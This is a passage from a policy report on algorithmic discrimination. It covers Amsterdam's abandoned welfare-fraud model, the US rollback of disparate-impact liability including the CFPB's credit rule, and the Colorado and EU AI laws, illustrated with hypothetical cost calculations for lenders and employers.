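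The project's purpose was political, and recipients never accepted it. Kersing (2026) argues in *The Digital Welfare State*, a Dutch doctoral thesis, that claims of objectivity hide the political choices in the design of such systems. One such choice here was to look for errors in applications rather than for people missing out on benefits. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, thought the many protocols had obscured questions the council ought to have debated, such as when profiling is justified. However, the city was not entirely free to choose. Its spokesperson said the national welfare system creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish people.

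The technical and political explanations describe separate problems. Better data might have produced a model that met the city's metric, but the Participation Council would still have opposed it. Even with the council's support, the model would have sent too many people to investigators.

### Whether stopping counts as success

Amsterdam officials had said in advance that the system had to be fair and better than caseworkers. They tested it on a limited number of people, could not show it was fair, and stopped. Oversight there worked compared with Rotterdam, where the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its model for bias against vulnerable groups.

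Caseworkers then went back to screening applicants themselves. The city's analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. The city promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

Groot Wassink wrote in a 2024 letter to councillors (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*) that bias cannot be prevented, because every person has it. He pointed out that a second employee checks every decision, and he planned a trial of random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion.

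Random checks can reveal a bias that ordinary investigations hide. Suppose caseworkers investigate 100 women and 50 men and find errors in 40% of each group, which looks even-handed. If random checks then found errors in 5% of women's applications and 10% of men's, the office would know that it was overlooking many errors by men. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) had recommended random samples in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, their advice on Rotterdam's profiling, to stop a model from learning only from people already under suspicion.

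Stopping Smart Check protected future applicants from a tool with no proven benefit, but it did not make their treatment fairer than it had been in 2019. The most useful thing the city paid for may have been the evidence about its caseworkers, which it could have collected without building a model.

It could not have learned everything in advance, though. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Her point supports running small, reversible pilots and asking the people who would be harmed by mistakes whether the possible benefit is worth the risk.

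### What benefit recipients accept

Those people may want something different from the wider public. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics surveyed more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents chose between a human official who would take, for example, eight weeks to decide a benefit claim and a faster AI system with a 5–30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting it.

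*Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports that many people would give up a little accuracy for speed, but that benefit recipients were significantly less willing to do so. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients judged the other group's opinion more accurately.

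Telling participants that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly. Many British participants preferred a human caseworker even if the AI was equally fast and accurate. The choices were hypothetical, and people who had actually waited eight weeks for money might answer differently. Still, this preference suggests that proving a system accurate and fair would not win everyone over.

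A general opinion poll can hide this opposition. About 20% of the American sample received benefits, roughly their share of the population. If 60% of non-recipients and 30% of recipients accepted a system, the poll would show 54% support, although 70% of the people the system judged were against it. A city that relied on such a poll might unexpectedly meet the kind of opposition Amsterdam met.

Lima and colleagues found that people broadly approved of algorithms that treat everyone alike but were divided over those that favour marginalised groups. Public support therefore depends on how people understand an intervention as well as on what it does. American politicians have fought over how to understand such interventions in their arguments about disparate impact.

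### How federal agencies withdrew from disparate impact

Amsterdam's alderman could switch off his own system, but a government that wants private lenders and employers to treat groups more fairly has to give them a reason to do so. In the United States, the disparate-impact doctrine, which covers unintended harm, had provided one since the 1970s.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and directs the Attorney General to repeal or amend the regulations that apply the doctrine to recipients of federal money. It also calls for a review of pending cases and existing court settlements.

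Agencies then rewrote their rules. In June 2026, the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding its disparate-impact provisions (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July, rescinding a rule that ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) called a key tool. The department now treats a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the harm is intentional. In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

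KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that the health department has also removed the disparate impact doctrine from its rules on race discrimination by organisations it funds. This affects systems like the commercial score that underestimated Black patients' needs, because its designers had left race out and nobody had shown that they meant to discriminate. In employment, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines.

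The change that matters most for lending algorithms is a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. It removes the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau removed the test because the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and it reads those words as not referring to an action's effects, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) summarises.

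The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposed rule. It acknowledged that most were opposed and adopted the rule unchanged, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. People who write to regulators are not a random sample of the public, so the comments are weak evidence of what most Americans want. But they do show that the pressure for the change came from the administration rather than from the consultation.

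### What the order could not repeal

An executive order cannot cancel a statute or a Supreme Court ruling. The Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. In 2015 the Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes. A rejected job applicant can therefore still sue an employer for disparate impact, although federal officials are unlikely to help.

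Lenders can also still face disparate-impact claims in housing and under many state laws, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to keep doing disparate-impact analysis. But the order directs the Attorney General to decide whether federal law overrides those state laws.

Opponents have challenged the credit rule in court. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a guide for consumer lawyers, describes a case in the District of Columbia. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed another on 29 October 2026. If either case succeeds, lenders may have to restore the tests they have just dropped.

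### The charge that the doctrine produces quotas

The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, states the critics' principle that American law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and should treat people as individuals rather than as members of a group. On this reading, a difference in results is not evidence of wrongdoing, because groups may differ in training, age or interests for reasons unrelated to the employer.

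Their best practical argument concerns incentives. The order claims that the doctrine "all but requires" firms to consider race and "engage in racial balancing", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). Even if no statute mentions quotas, an employer with a good test may find it cheaper to adjust its hiring than to defend the test.

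Suppose an employer's test selects women at 70% of the rate for men. Proving that the test predicts performance would require a $200,000 study, and the employer would still have a 10% chance of losing a $2 million case, for an expected cost of $400,000. Hiring a few more women with lower scores, until their selection rate passes 80% of men's, might cost $100,000 in lost output. A cautious employer would do that without saying so. It would then be treating applicants differently because of their sex, which discrimination law was meant to end.

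The order exaggerates when it adds that a difference in outcomes creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination (quoted in Gaston, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Takes Aim at Disparate-Impact Liability*). Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that an employer is not liable if business necessity justifies a policy's effect. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling also required claimants to show that a particular policy caused the disparity, partly to keep defendants from resorting to quotas.

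Defenders of disparate impact also argue that proof of intent is a poor test for software. A developer who chooses medical costs as a label may not be thinking about race, and the model itself has no intent for an applicant to prove. Without the doctrine, a company could knowingly keep a label that disadvantages a racial group and argue that it never meant to harm anyone. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* accuses the administration of misunderstanding the law, and objects that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to lift protections that claimants have already won.

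The reply is strongest where a deployer can narrow a gap without using anyone's race in its decisions. Changing the label in the health algorithm narrowed the gap this way and brought the result closer to the programme's purpose. The reply is weaker where proving business necessity is slow and expensive, because the employer in the example has a good defence and still prefers not to use it. Neither side has good evidence on how often real firms do this. Upstart, at least, turned down a fairer model that its monitor proposed, so pressure from civil rights groups does not always make a firm aim for equal numbers.

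Legally protecting firms that search for less discriminatory alternatives would also weaken their incentive to hire to meet a numerical target, as long as the protection did not depend on the ratio they ended up with.

### What a lender now gains by narrowing a gap

A hypothetical lender can switch to a model with a smaller racial gap at a cost of $50,000 a year in extra defaults. If it keeps its current model and loses a disparate-impact case, it will pay $5 million. In the table's scenario, the new credit rule removes most of that legal risk for personal loans but little of it for mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act still covers.

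| | Any loan, old rule | Personal loans, new rule | Mortgages, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing a case with the present model | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Expected cost of keeping it | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Cost of the fairer model | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Fairer model | Present model | Fairer model |

Nothing about the two models has changed. The lender drops the fairer one for personal loans because a regulator reinterpreted four words.

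Closing a gap can now also create a legal risk. If someone could accuse the lender of choosing the fairer model because of race, and that accusation had a 1% chance of costing $5 million, the risk would add $50,000 to the model's expected cost, for a total of $100,000. The lender would then keep its present model for mortgages too.

The credit rule increases this risk for lenders that want to help groups that have had trouble getting credit. Special-purpose credit programmes let lenders offer loans on terms designed for such a group. The new rule adds prohibitions and conditions to these programmes. The bureau questioned whether for-profit lenders could base them on race or sex, citing the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. NCLC believes the rule practically eliminates the programmes for for-profit lenders. The bureau has also withdrawn a 2020 guide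 to setting up the programmes, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

Lenders that treated fair lending mainly as a legal cost can therefore save money by doing less, while those that believed in it have lost some of their legal protection for pursuing it. A lender that profits from finding creditworthy people whom its rivals overlook is the least affected, because its reason for narrowing the gap never depended on the regulator.

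### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado tried to give deployers a more specific duty in its 2024 AI law, which requires them to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, intended or not, by systems that make important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A deployer is presumed to have taken reasonable care if it runs a risk-management programme, assesses its systems every year and lets people appeal. Because the presumption depends on following this procedure, a deployer can qualify without narrowing any gap between groups. The law also states that using a system to widen a pool of applicants or redress past discrimination does not count as discrimination, which protects deployers that make efforts federal policy now discourages.

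Governor Jared Polis signed the law but objected that it regulated results regardless of intent, and he worried that differing state rules would burden technology companies. Businesses pressed for changes, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump singled out the law in another executive order, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects.

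The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats systems that evaluate people for jobs, credit or public benefits as high-risk. Most of the duties for such systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until technical standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Industry had asked for more time, and the Commission argued that companies could not comply efficiently without the standards. Civil society groups saw the delay as weakening people's rights.

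Those were the positions at the end of 2025, when both timetables were still under negotiation, so neither set of dates reliably shows what applies in December 2026.

The delays weaken the incentive to comply early. A company that prepared for Colorado's first deadline spent money that a slower rival could keep, so after a second postponement it would be sensible to wait. European deployers that break the high-risk rules will eventually risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but those fines give them little reason to fix a system this year while the start date keeps being postponed.

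Amsterdam had already done much of what the European law will require of public bodies that deploy such systems. It assessed the risks to human rights, kept people in charge of the final decision and listed the system in a public register. The law does not set a maximum gap between groups, so even if all its duties had been in force, an alderman with an inconclusive bias test would still have had to decide whether to continue.
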